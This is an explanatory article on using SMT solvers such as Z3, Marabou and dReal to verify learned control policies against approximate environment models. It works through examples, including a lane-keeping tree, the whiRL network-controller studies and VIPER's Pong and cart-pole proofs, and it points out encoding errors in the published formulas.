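# Verifying learned agents with SMT solvers when the environment model is only approximate

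## What is being verified, and what does the solver's answer mean?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system obeys a stated rule in every situation its description allows. Engineers first applied it to processors and software, and researchers now also apply it to agents trained by machine learning. They write the agent, its environment and the rule as one logical formula and give it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers and other data can be made true. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is a widely used SMT solver. A proof obtained this way covers the environment as the formula describes it. When that description is only approximate, whether the proof also covers the real environment is a separate and harder question.

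### Policies, environments and specifications

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated vehicle, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. At every moment the environment is in some state, usually a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The policy is the rule that maps the state, or the part of it that the agent observes, to an action. Training changes the policy, and verification usually starts after training, when the policy is a fixed function. Many policies are neural networks. Others are decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and end in a "leaf" that holds an action.

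The true dynamics are how the real environment moves from one state to the next when the agent acts. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also uses. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A safety proof can ignore the reward function and the discount factor because it depends only on which states can follow which.

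The policy and the environment form a closed loop, in which each step's output is the input to the next. One run of the loop produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A specification is a logical formula that defines which trajectories are acceptable, such as "no state on the trajectory is a collision".

Some checks need only the policy, not a description of how the robot moves. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the property to verify is that its policy never picks "forward", whatever the sensor noise within a given bound. But a policy can pass such a check at every step and still end in a collision, because small errors compound over a long run. Ruling that out requires reasoning about whole trajectories, which depend on the robot's dynamics. Marzari and colleagues limit this kind of analysis to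 cases where the dynamics are "known or can be conservatively approximated".

A small closed loop shows how such a proof works. The state is a number x, such as a vehicle's offset from the middle of its lane, and the action is a number u. The abstract model, the symbolic description that the solver uses in place of the true dynamics, is x' = x + u, where x' is the next state. The policy is a tree with three leaves: u = −0.5 if x is above 0.4, u = +0.5 if x is below −0.4, and u = 0 otherwise. The specification is that x stays between −1 and 1.

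### How an SMT solver searches

Formulas consist of atoms, the smallest pieces that are true or false by themselves, such as x > 0.4, which "and", "or" and "not" join together. Two older kinds of program each handle half of the difficulty. A SAT solver is very good at the "and"s and "or"s but treats each atom as a bare symbol and knows no arithmetic. A theory solver can decide whether a plain list of inequalities has a solution, but it has no way of dealing with "or". One could expand the formula into all the separate lists that its "or"s allow and check them in turn. The number of lists often grows exponentially, though, and Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, dismiss that route as too inefficient. They describe the alternative that most solvers had adopted by then:

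1. Treat every atom as a symbol that is simply true or false, and forget the arithmetic.
2. Let the SAT solver look for truth values that make the whole formula true. If there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable.
3. Otherwise pass the chosen atoms to the theory solver. If numbers exist that fit them all, the formula is satisfiable.
4. If no such numbers exist, the theory solver returns a lemma, a new clause that forbids the clashing combination. Add it to the formula and go back to step 2.

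*Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, traces the search on the formula (x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0. The formula requires x + y < 0 to be true. Suppose the search then makes both x > 0 and y > 0 true. The three inequalities are compatible if they are treated only as true/false symbols. But the arithmetic solver finds that two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum, and it returns the lemma "not x > 0, or not y > 0". The search withdraws its last choice and makes y > 0 false, which allows a solution such as x = 1 and y = −2.

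The size of the lemma matters a good deal in practice. The theory solver could forbid the entire assignment it received, but that assignment may contain thousands of atoms, and the resulting clause would exclude almost nothing else. A lemma built from only the few conflicting atoms excludes every assignment that gives those atoms the same values. Modern solvers also check partial assignments during the search and back up to the point of conflict instead of starting again.

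Nieuwenhuis and colleagues call their version of the scheme DPLL(T). The letters stand for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose search procedure from the early 1960s it extends, and T is the theory. Z3's developers now write CDCL(T), for "conflict-driven clause learning". An "unsatisfiable" from this loop amounts to a proof because each lemma is a truth of arithmetic, so adding it never discards a real solution. The loop must end as long as the theory solver can settle every list it receives, because a formula has finitely many atoms, and so finitely many assignments, and each lemma removes at least one assignment.

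Z3 has had this architecture since its first version in 2007, according to slides by de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger (2016), and was first used in tools for checking and testing programs. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, by Bjørner and Nachmanson, describes the theories it now handles. For linear constraints over real numbers, Z3 keeps a lower and an upper bound on each variable and uses a form of the simplex method to find values within all the bounds. For polynomials, it tries a series of faster techniques first and uses a complete decision procedure if they fail. It translates fixed-width machine integers, called bit-vectors, into Boolean logic, and it reduces floating-point numbers to bit-vectors. It also handles arrays, strings and structured data such as lists. Exponentials and sines are not polynomials, and Z3 can fail to solve even an equation as simple as 2ˣ =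 3.

### Asking for a violation

The solver searches for one assignment that works, but a safety claim is about all states, so one proves the claim by asserting its negation. *Overview*, in the tutorial for cvc5, another SMT solver, explains that if nothing satisfies both the assumptions and the negated conclusion, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For an agent, the assumptions are the policy, the abstract model and the permitted states, and the negated conclusion is that the specification fails. The solver can give three possible answers.

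"Satisfiable" means that a violation exists in the abstract model, and the solver can return the numbers that produce it. These are the counterexample. (Logicians call any satisfying assignment a "model" of the formula, which has nothing to do with a model of the environment.)

"Unsatisfiable" means that no values satisfy the formula. Where the state is a real number, that one answer covers infinitely many states. As cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* describes, some solvers can support the answer with a step-by-step proof for a separate program to check, and with an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the assertions that already contradict one another. If a typing error makes the assumptions contradictory, say by requiring x to be both above 1 and below −1, every query built on them is unsatisfiable and the "proof" is worthless. Running the query once without the negated specification catches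 this, because the answer should then be "satisfiable".

An answer of "unknown" gives no information about whether the agent is safe. It means that the solver's method is incomplete for that class of formula, or that the solver reached a limit on time or memory. A run that someone stops after a day is equally uninformative. A long search that finds no violation is not even weak evidence that none exists, because the difficulty may lie entirely in the arithmetic.

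### The three-leaf policy, worked through

Z3 reads a standard input language, SMT-LIB (2026), whose current release is from March of that year. Microsoft's *Basic Commands* explains the few commands needed: `declare-const` introduces an unknown, `assert` adds a constraint, and `check-sat` starts the search. The query below is satisfiable exactly when one step can take x out of the range from −1 to 1. In the query, `ite` means "if, then, else", operators come before their arguments, and `y` stands for x'.

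```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (and (<= (- 1.0) x) (<= x 1.0)))
(assert (= u (ite (> x 0.4) (- 0.5)
             (ite (< x (- 0.4)) 0.5 0.0))))
(assert (= y (+ x u)))
(assert (or (> y 1.0) (< y (- 1.0))))
(check-sat)
```

The four assertions encode the permitted states, the policy, the abstract model and the violation. Because there are only three leaves, the answer is easy to find by hand.

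| Leaf | Action u | Next state x' |
|---|---|---|
| x above 0.4, up to 1 | −0.5 | above −0.1, up to 0.5 |
| x from −1 to below −0.4 | +0.5 | from −0.5 to below 0.1 |
| x from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 | from −0.4 to 0.4 |

The next value ranges from −0.5, at x = −1, to 0.5, at x = 1. No row has a next value near 1 or −1, so the query is unsatisfiable.

A DPLL(T) search reaches the same result through much the same cases, in an order that depends on its heuristics. Suppose it begins with x > 0.4, which forces u = −0.5, and guesses that the violation is x' > 1. The arithmetic solver rejects this because x is at most 1, so x' is at most 0.5. The resulting lemma is "not u = −0.5, or not x' > 1"; it omits the atom x > 0.4, which played no part in the conflict. The search then tries the other violation, x' < −1. This would require x < −0.5, which contradicts x > 0.4, so the new lemma includes that atom.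 Both violations are now ruled out for the first leaf. The other two leaves fail in the same way, after at most two conflicts each, leaving no assignments to try.

The query covers one step, but its result extends to every later step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is still in that range after one step, so the same result applies to the next step, and so on. A set of safe states is an inductive invariant if it contains all the starting states and no single step can leave it. The range from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant for this closed loop. Barrett and Tinelli give the general form in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. One formula describes the initial states and another describes the transitions. Two queries must both be unsatisfiable: one for an initial state that violates the property, and one for a transition from a state that has the property to a state that doesn't. They also describe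 a variant for properties that can't be proved from a single previous step, which assumes the property over several consecutive steps before testing the next one. Bounded model checking instead chains a fixed number of transitions together and looks for a violation at the end of the chain. It is good for finding counterexamples, but finding none within twenty steps does not rule out a violation at the twenty-first.

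### Proofs, tests and the equation in the middle

Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that trying every input is a proof if a function has finitely many. Even then, there may be too many inputs to try. One of cvc5's examples checks whether an even 32-bit integer multiplied by another 32-bit integer can give 1 in machine arithmetic. There are about nine billion billion pairs, and trying them at a billion a second would take nearly three hundred years. The solver instead uses the structure of multiplication to reach the answer "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such pair exists.

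The three-leaf policy takes real-number inputs, so no finite number of tests can cover them all. Suppose training had left a defective fourth leaf that outputs u = +0.5 when x is between 0.73 and 0.74, which moves x to about 1.23. Testing the policy at intervals of 0.1 from −1 to 1 misses the defect, and testing it at a hundred uniformly random starting points misses it about 61 percent of the time. When the extra leaf is included in the solver's query, the query becomes satisfiable and the solver returns a state in that interval.

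Testing on the real system has the advantage of running under the true dynamics, while the solver's only description of them is the third assertion. Any unsatisfiable core for the query has to include that assertion, since without it y could be any number and a violation would be trivial to find. The assertion encodes x' = x + u, which was assumed rather than derived from the environment or measured. Suppose someone had wired the actuator backwards, so that the real next state is x − u. At x = 1 the policy outputs −0.5, and the state moves to 1.5, out of the range in one step. Z3 would still return "unsatisfiable", and that answer would still be correct about the formula.

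## How are a learned policy and its environment written as a formula?

The three-leaf query needed one assertion each for the permitted states, the policy, the abstract model and the violation. The query for a larger agent has the same four parts, but the policy and the abstract model are much harder to write, because the policy may be a network with hundreds of neurons and the model has to link each state to the next over a whole run.

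### Trees and ReLU networks

Each leaf of a decision tree becomes an implication: if the tests on the path to the leaf have the required results, the policy takes the action stored there. Exactly one leaf applies to any state, so for a tree with 500 leaves, the solver has at most 500 cases to consider per decision. VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a tree to imitate a neural policy partly for this reason.

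A neuron in a network adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function that suits solvers best is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with two such neurons replaces the tree in the lane example:

```
h1 = ReLU(x - 0.4)
h2 = ReLU(-x - 0.4)
u  = h2 - h1
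```

Written as a case split, the first neuron is

```
(x - 0.4 >= 0  and  h1 = x - 0.4)   or   (x - 0.4 < 0  and  h1 = 0)
```

The arithmetic in either case is linear. Two neurons give four combinations of "active" (positive sum) and "inactive". The neurons can't both be active, because x would have to be at least 0.4 and at most −0.4. If only h1 is active, u is 0.4 − x and the next state is 0.4. If only h2 is active, the next state is −0.4. If neither is active, x stays unchanged, between −0.4 and 0.4. No step takes x outside the range from −1 to 1, so this policy passes too.

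Each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations of active and inactive states. A small network with 48 ReLUs has 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Many are contradictory, and a solver can rule out large groups with a single lemma, but it isn't guaranteed to rule out enough to make the search practical.

The difficulty is inherent to the problem, because ReLUs can express logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "or". Similarly, 1 − a is "not a". For a real number a between 0 and 1, the expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero makes a real-valued input act as a true-or-false one. Combining these expressions turns any Boolean formula into a question about what a ReLU network can output. Verifying such networks is therefore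 NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, including Boolean satisfiability. Marzari and colleagues credit this result to the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced Reluplex.

### Specialised solvers

Reluplex is an SMT solver for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method. Its main idea is to delay case splits. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU constraint, repairs one such pair at a time, and splits into cases only when repairs to the same neuron keep failing. Its successor, Marabou, can also divide a query into parts and solve them in parallel.

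Much of the later progress came from computing bounds. If x lies between 0.5 and 1, the sum inside h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so h1 must be active and needs no split. A tool can carry such bounds through a network layer by layer to get a range that contains every possible output. If that range excludes the violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool can use a method called branch and bound, which cuts the input region in two, or splits on one neuron, and computes tighter bounds for each part.

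α,β-CROWN, which does this on graphics processors, won the field's annual competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and earn 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses the DPLL(T) scheme, as Z3 does, with a theory solver based on bounds. Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools.

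That ranking isn't enough to choose a tool for a small controller. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) compares Marabou, α,β-CROWN and Gurobi on the same queries. Gurobi is a general optimizer for mixed-integer programs, in which a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is active. With a limit of ten minutes per query, only Gurobi resolved every query about the two smallest policies for allocating radio capacity. On a deeper policy, Marabou found up to 30 percent more violations than Gurobi, and on another, α,β-CROWN finished every query.

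### One decision or a whole run

Each of these queries is about a single decision, like the earlier check that a robot facing an obstacle never picks "forward". The environment's dynamics don't appear in the formula, so a mistake about them can't make the answer wrong.

Marzari and colleagues call such checks "step-wise" and checks of whole trajectories "multi-step". They also classify methods as formal or probabilistic and by the strength of the guarantee. Nearly all the mature tools are step-wise. The only formal multi-step method in their table certifies neural Lyapunov functions. These are learned functions that decrease steadily along every run, which shows that the system settles down.

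Their benchmarks are also step-wise and test how sensor noise affects fully connected ReLU policies for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, cart-pole balancing and lunar landing. On a standard collision-avoidance property, many tools performed similarly. On the other policies, bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. Computing the whole set of states in which the policy makes a forbidden choice is more demanding. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method called PREMAP covered 90.8 percent of the set in 12.8 seconds.

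The survey reports no standardized benchmarks for multi-step verification. It lists the environment as an open problem because most methods "assume known or accurately approximated dynamics", while real systems face disturbances, model mismatch and changing conditions.

Control researchers share a set of closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. Several of these controllers learned from a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning. In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly slows, and the tool has to show that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. The benchmarks come with their equations of motion. One, a simple model of a car, adds an error of at most 0.0001 to the equation for speed. The tools' proofs don't cover any larger difference between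 the equations and a real car.

### Three ways to handle time

Write I(s) for "s is a starting state", B(s) for "s is bad", and T(s, s') for "the closed loop can go from s to s' in one step". T contains both the policy and the abstract model. Bounded model checking, also called unrolling, then becomes a single formula for a run of k steps that includes a bad state:

```
I(s0)  and  T(s0,s1)  and ... and  T(s(k-1),sk)
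       and  (B(s0) or B(s1) or ... or B(sk))
```

The formula needs a separate copy of the policy for every decision in the run. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) points out that using t copies of a network with n neurons raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n).

The three-leaf policy with the defective fourth leaf, which outputs +0.5 when x is between 0.73 and 0.74, shows how the methods differ. Suppose every run starts with x between −0.4 and 0.4, where the policy does nothing. The specification still requires x to stay between −1 and 1. Unrolling finds no violation at 20 steps or at 1,000.

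The whole range from −1 to 1 is not an inductive invariant. The solver returns a counterexample such as x = 0.735, which is within the range but moves to 1.235 in one step. No run from the permitted starting states reaches x = 0.735, but the one-step query allows any safe state as its first state.

With k-induction, the solver looks for k consecutive good states followed by a bad one. For k = 2, this requires a good state that leads into the interval from 0.73 to 0.74. The query is unsatisfiable because the ordinary leaves never produce a value above 0.5 and the defective leaf produces values of about 1.23. Together with an unrolled check that the first two states of every run are good, this proves safety for runs of any length.

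The same result follows from a smaller inductive invariant, the range from −0.4 to 0.4. This range contains every starting state and only safe states, and no step leaves it. Checking this takes only one copy of the policy. Finding the set is harder, but several methods help, such as policy predicate abstraction, which builds one from yes-or-no facts about the state.

| Method | What an "unsatisfiable" answer proves | What stays open |
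|---|---|---|
| Unrolling to k steps | No violation in the first k steps | Everything after step k |
| k-induction, with its unrolled check | No violation in a run of any length | If the query is satisfiable, nothing is settled; a larger k may help, or no k may |
| Inductive invariant | No violation in a run of any length | If the check fails, another set may still work |

Both unlimited proofs for the defective policy rely on the model having no transition into the interval around 0.735. If a gust of wind pushed the real vehicle there, the next action would take it out of its lane. The proof for the original policy, which lacks the bad leaf, still holds if a gust leaves the vehicle anywhere from −1 to 1, because its invariant is that entire range.

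### The whiRL studies

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL that unrolls learned controllers for computer networks and passes the resulting queries to Marabou. One of the controllers, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. Its input is 30 numbers, three measurements for each of its last ten rate changes, and its neural network has a single layer of 48 neurons. Aurora originally used the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function, which Marabou couldn't handle, so the researchers retrained it with ReLUs, and their results are about that version.

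The abstract model contains very few assumptions about the Internet. In each step, the history shifts by one place and a new entry is added, whose measurements can take essentially any value within their permitted range. Such a model is an over-approximation because it allows every transition that the true dynamics allow, and many more. A proof then needs no theory of how traffic behaves, but a counterexample may involve a history that no real network would produce.

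Some properties, called liveness properties, require that something good eventually happens. An unrolled query checks such a property by searching for a loop that never visits a good state. Aurora should eventually lower its rate when packet losses stay high, and whiRL found no violating loop of up to 8 steps before reaching the 24-hour limit at 9 steps. Aurora should also eventually raise its rate when conditions stay excellent, but whiRL found a two-step loop in which the policy keeps lowering the rate until it reaches the minimum. whiRL also found a one-step failure in which Aurora held its rate steady despite heavy losses.

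The successor, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used it to search for k consecutive states, starting from any state, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, a good state occurs at least once in every k steps. For the property about persistent losses, the query was unsatisfiable at k = 5, after about four and a half hours. This proved the property for runs of unlimited length; unrolling had left it unresolved at 9 steps.

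For excellent conditions, Amir and colleagues report a proof at k = 2. The proof rules out any loop of two states without an increase, but the earlier counterexample is such a loop, so the two results can't both be true of the same network and formula. The later paper says only that whiRL could not verify the property, and doesn't mention the counterexample. Perhaps the networks came from different training runs. Neither result is safe to rely on until someone reruns both queries on one network.

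Pensieve picks the quality of each piece of a streamed video. In up to 8 steps, whiRL found no case of Pensieve persistently choosing high quality on a very slow connection. The later tool proved a property of this kind at k = 1 in about 20 minutes, assuming that each four-second piece takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster, and whiRL found that it could try to schedule jobs when no capacity was free. The later study showed that this was not a rare case, because the policy ranks scheduling job number two above waiting whenever the queue holds identical jobs, however busy the cluster is.

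Finding an invariant is undecidable in general, so in whiRL 2.0 a person chooses which quantity to bound, and the tool then searches for the bound by binary search. On Aurora, this gave limits such as the largest rate cut the policy can make under excellent conditions. Several copies of Aurora, trained on the same data to similar rewards, followed different rules outside that data. Some reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent loss measurements, and others to the absolute size of those measurements.

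### Dynamics with curves in them

Every transition formula so far has been linear, and a solver can always reach an answer for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, given enough time and memory. Physical systems are rarely linear. In the cruise-control benchmark, air drag grows with the square of the speed, and in the simple car model, the change in position depends on the sine and cosine of the heading. Both models are also differential equations, which give rates of change, while a step-by-step query needs a rule for the next state. A common choice is forward Euler, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length and adds the result to the current state. This introduces a small error of its own.

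Alfred Tarski proved in the mid-twentieth century that formulas with polynomials remain decidable. The classic method that practical solvers use, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables.

Formulas that contain sines are undecidable in general, with or without exponentials. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, and π can be defined in the same language as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is zero. A procedure that decided all such formulas could therefore decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that formulas with exponentials but no sines are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true.

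dReal is an SMT solver that gets around this by changing the question. The user picks a small positive number δ. For variables with fixed bounds, dReal then gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" has its usual meaning. "δ-satisfiable" means that the formula becomes satisfiable if every equation and inequality may be off by up to δ. Take the condition x² + 0.0001 ≤ 0, which no real number meets. With δ = 0.001 the weakened condition is x² + 0.0001 ≤ 0.001, and x = 0 meets it, so dReal may report δ-satisfiable.

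For a safety query, only a "satisfiable" answer from dReal is unreliable. *Introspection Learning* (Serrano and Warren, 2019) explains that an "unsatisfiable" answer is genuine, and that running the network on the returned state can expose a false alarm about a policy. The number δ is a tolerance inside the formula and doesn't measure how far the formula is from the real environment.

The closed-loop tools in the ARCH competition instead compute a set that is certain to contain every state the equations can reach, for instance by replacing a sine with a polynomial plus a bounded remainder. If that set contains no bad states, the equations are safe for the period analyzed. If it does contain one, the cause may be a real violation or a loose bound.

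### Queries while the policy is still learning

A solver can also check a policy during training. Serrano and Warren did this with a simulated lunar lander whose policy network had two layers of 32 neurons. Every 100 episodes, they used dReal to find states where the lander was to the side of the landing zone and the policy would steer it further away. They added these states to the agent's stored experience as failures with a reward of −100, although the agent had never visited them. Over twenty runs, agents trained this way solved the task after 893 episodes on average. The ordinary agents, on average, failed to solve it within 500,000 time steps.

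They also put the bad-steering question to saved copies of the agents from four points in training, with ten seconds per query:

| Answer | Ordinary training | With solver queries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable: no such state exists | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Satisfiable: such a state exists | 68.1% | 42.1% |
| Timeout | 25.6% | 34.0% |

Failures fell by 26 percentage points, but about 8 of those points became timeouts rather than proofs. On another selection of queries, the share of proofs was 85.3 percent against 83.3 percent, so most of the benefit was confined to the behavior that the training had targeted. In a typical run, the agent also had more proofs early in training than at the end. Serrano and Warren attribute this to the query schedule and to forgetting, probably in states that the finished policy no longer reaches.

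Eliyahu and colleagues found less change during training in Aurora. The properties that the final network satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held.

The most detailed study is by Zangooei and colleagues, whose tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same policy. One copy receives an input x and the other a slightly altered input x + s, and the solvers search for a pair whose actions differ too much or in the wrong direction. For Pensieve, a violation might be a small rise in measured network speed that makes the policy lower the video quality by three or more of its six levels. Six pairs of levels are that far apart, and diffRL sends each to the solvers as a separate query with a ten-minute limit.

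They ran these queries on copies of Pensieve saved at successive points in training, beginning with the untrained network. In the larger of two versions, violations were more common early in training and proofs became more common later. Some queries that had been proved safe became unsafe after further training, so a proof about one saved copy doesn't carry over to the next. A few violations remained at the end of training. The smaller version, with 27,142 parameters instead of 103,174, earned almost the same reward and left about 45 percent fewer queries undecided.

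diffRL found that in CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of users, changing the inputs by 0.001 could raise an allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. This happened in a state with little traffic and few active devices.

For Aurora, they checked three properties. All three solvers proved every property when each input was restricted to the middle 70 percent of its range. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of all three, and the other two solvers timed out. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so restricting each to 70 percent of its range leaves only about 4 percent of the volume of the input space. Each check covers a single decision, so some of the violations may need histories that never occur. Ruling those out requires a model of how one measurement leads to the next.

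## What did Z3 prove about trained Pong and cart-pole policies?

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) verified policies for three environments. Their method, VIPER, turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, and their proofs are about the trees. They had an exact model of how one state leads to the next for a toy version of Pong, but no model for the Atari game Pong. They used approximations for cart-pole, in which a cart moves sideways to keep a hinged pole upright.

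### From a network to a tree

A tree can learn to copy a network by training to predict its actions in recorded play, but the tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited, for which it has no training data. An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by repeating three steps: the current tree plays, the network labels each new state with the action it would have taken there, and a new tree trains on all the labelled states so far.

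VIPER adds weights to this scheme. In most states a wrong action does little harm, while in a few it loses the game. Many networks supply a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows the network afterwards. VIPER picks training states with a probability proportional to

```
V(s) - (smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a)
```

where V(s) is the estimated future reward if the network chooses the action. The tree then spends its nodes on the states where the choice matters. On Atari Pong, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and a DAgger tree needed 7,967.

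Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much less reward a policy trained with such weights can get than the network. The bound covers average reward, not safety, and it assumes a type of training that doesn't exist for decision trees. The tree therefore needs its own verification, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network.

### Toy Pong, where the model is exact

In toy Pong, a ball bounces around a frictionless screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. A wall replaces the opponent. The state is five real numbers: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (v_x, v_y), and the paddle's position x_p. The policy chooses "left", "right" or "stay". The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step, and the paddle extends 4 units either side of its center. The player loses if the ball misses the paddle at the bottom.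 Because these rules define the game, the abstract model is the same as the true dynamics, apart from rounding in the game program.

The specification is that the player never loses, however long the game. To avoid unrolling the game indefinitely, Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The slowest ball needs 40 steps to travel 20 units down and 20 back up. A missed ball ends the game and never returns, and every return counts as a new start, so 40 unrolled steps cover a game of any length. The ball leaves the upper half between returns, so this condition is not an inductive invariant in the one-step sense, although they call it one. They also simplify the check so that it only has to show that a falling ball rises again.

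The network averaged the maximum score of 250 time steps over 50 games. The tree that VIPER extracted from it had 31 nodes and also played perfectly. But Z3 found that the tree can lose when the ball starts close to the side, because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others.

They found two repairs by examining the counterexample. The tree took a clearly bad action in one region of states, so the first repair added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. The second repair kept the original tree and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. For each repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Every check took less than 5 seconds.

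In the public NeurIPS reviews of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), one reviewer asked why changing the paddle was preferable to changing the policy. The choice hardly matters for a game, but it matters a lot for a physical machine. Lengthening the paddle changes the environment, so the proof holds only if someone also fits the longer paddle to the real machine.

### The transition formula as printed

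To write the game as a formula, Bastani and colleagues divide the state space into regions R1 to Rk. Within each region, the tree and the ball together follow a single linear rule. They print the transition from one step to the next in this form, where "=>" means "if, then" and A1 to Ak hold the coefficients of the rules:

```
(s(t-1) in R1  =>  s(t) = A1 s(t-1))   or  ...  or
(s(t-1) in Rk  =>  s(t) = Ak s(t-1))
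```

Another reviewer asked in the public reviews whether "or" was intended, correctly noting that it would make the formula always true. An "if, then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Each state lies in exactly one region, so if there are two or more regions, at least one of the statements has a false "if" part and is therefore true. One true statement is enough to make the whole "or" true, so the formula places no constraint on the next state.

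The three-leaf lane policy shows the effect. In the printed form, its transition would be

```
(x > 0.4           =>  x' = x - 0.5)   or
(x < -0.4          =>  x' = x + 0.5)   or
(-0.4 <= x <= 0.4  =>  x' = x)
```

At x = 0.9, the second line is true because 0.9 is not below −0.4, so the formula accepts x' = 7 as a next state.

The correction is to join the statements with "and":

```
(s(t-1) in R1  =>  s(t) = A1 s(t-1) + c1)   and  ...  and
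(s(t-1) in Rk  =>  s(t) = Ak s(t-1) + ck)
```

Now the one statement whose "if" part is true fixes the next state, and the others have no effect. An equivalent form keeps the "or" between the lines and replaces each "=>" with "and". The constants c1 to ck are a second, smaller correction, since a paddle that moves by a fixed distance needs them. (Adding a state variable that always equals 1 does the same job.)

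If Z3 had received the printed formula, it could have started the ball in the upper half and then placed it at y = 5, still falling, in all 40 later states. This breaks the return condition whatever the policy does, so Z3 would always have returned "satisfiable". The "unsatisfiable" results for the repaired game must have come from a different encoding, presumably the corrected one. The "or" is still in the conference proceedings version of Bastani and colleagues' paper.

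This slip could only have caused false alarms. The printed formula is an over-approximation, so "unsatisfiable" would still have been a valid proof. A formula that leaves out real transitions would be dangerous, because it could hide real failures. The toy Pong results give some reassurance that the encoding didn't do this. It first produced a losing start that matched a visible fault in the tree, and the answer changed only after that fault or the paddle was repaired.

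### Atari Pong, where there is no model

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari game, so they could not ask whether the tree ever loses. They checked local robustness instead, meaning how far the numbers in a given state can change before the policy's action changes. For a tree, this is a series of small optimization problems. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the nearest state that reaches that leaf, and the smallest of these distances is the answer. (The printed program maximizes the distance, which has no upper limit, where it should minimize it.)

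Bastani and colleagues did this for the 769-node tree at five random states. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also ran Reluplex on a neural policy at the same five states. Four of these runs took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex was also less precise, locating the distance to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. VIPER's teacher for the tree worked on images, so they trained a separate network on the numerical state for Reluplex to check.

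Like other checks of a single decision, these results don't show whether a policy wins the game. For example, a policy that always chose "stay" would lose despite being perfectly robust in every state.

### Cart-pole, where the model is approximate

The state of a cart-pole is four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall. A decision tree with one test and two leaves matched the network's full reward of 200.

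The goal for cart-pole was to prove that the pole never falls below a certain height from any start with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. The unlimited number of steps and the pole's nonlinear motion prevented a direct proof, so the proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the dynamics, s' = As + Ba, where s is the state and a is the action. Z3 proved this version in 1.5 seconds. The printed specification has another error. It joins "the run starts in the permitted region" and "the pole stays up" with "and" instead of "if, then", so any start outside the region counts as a violation.

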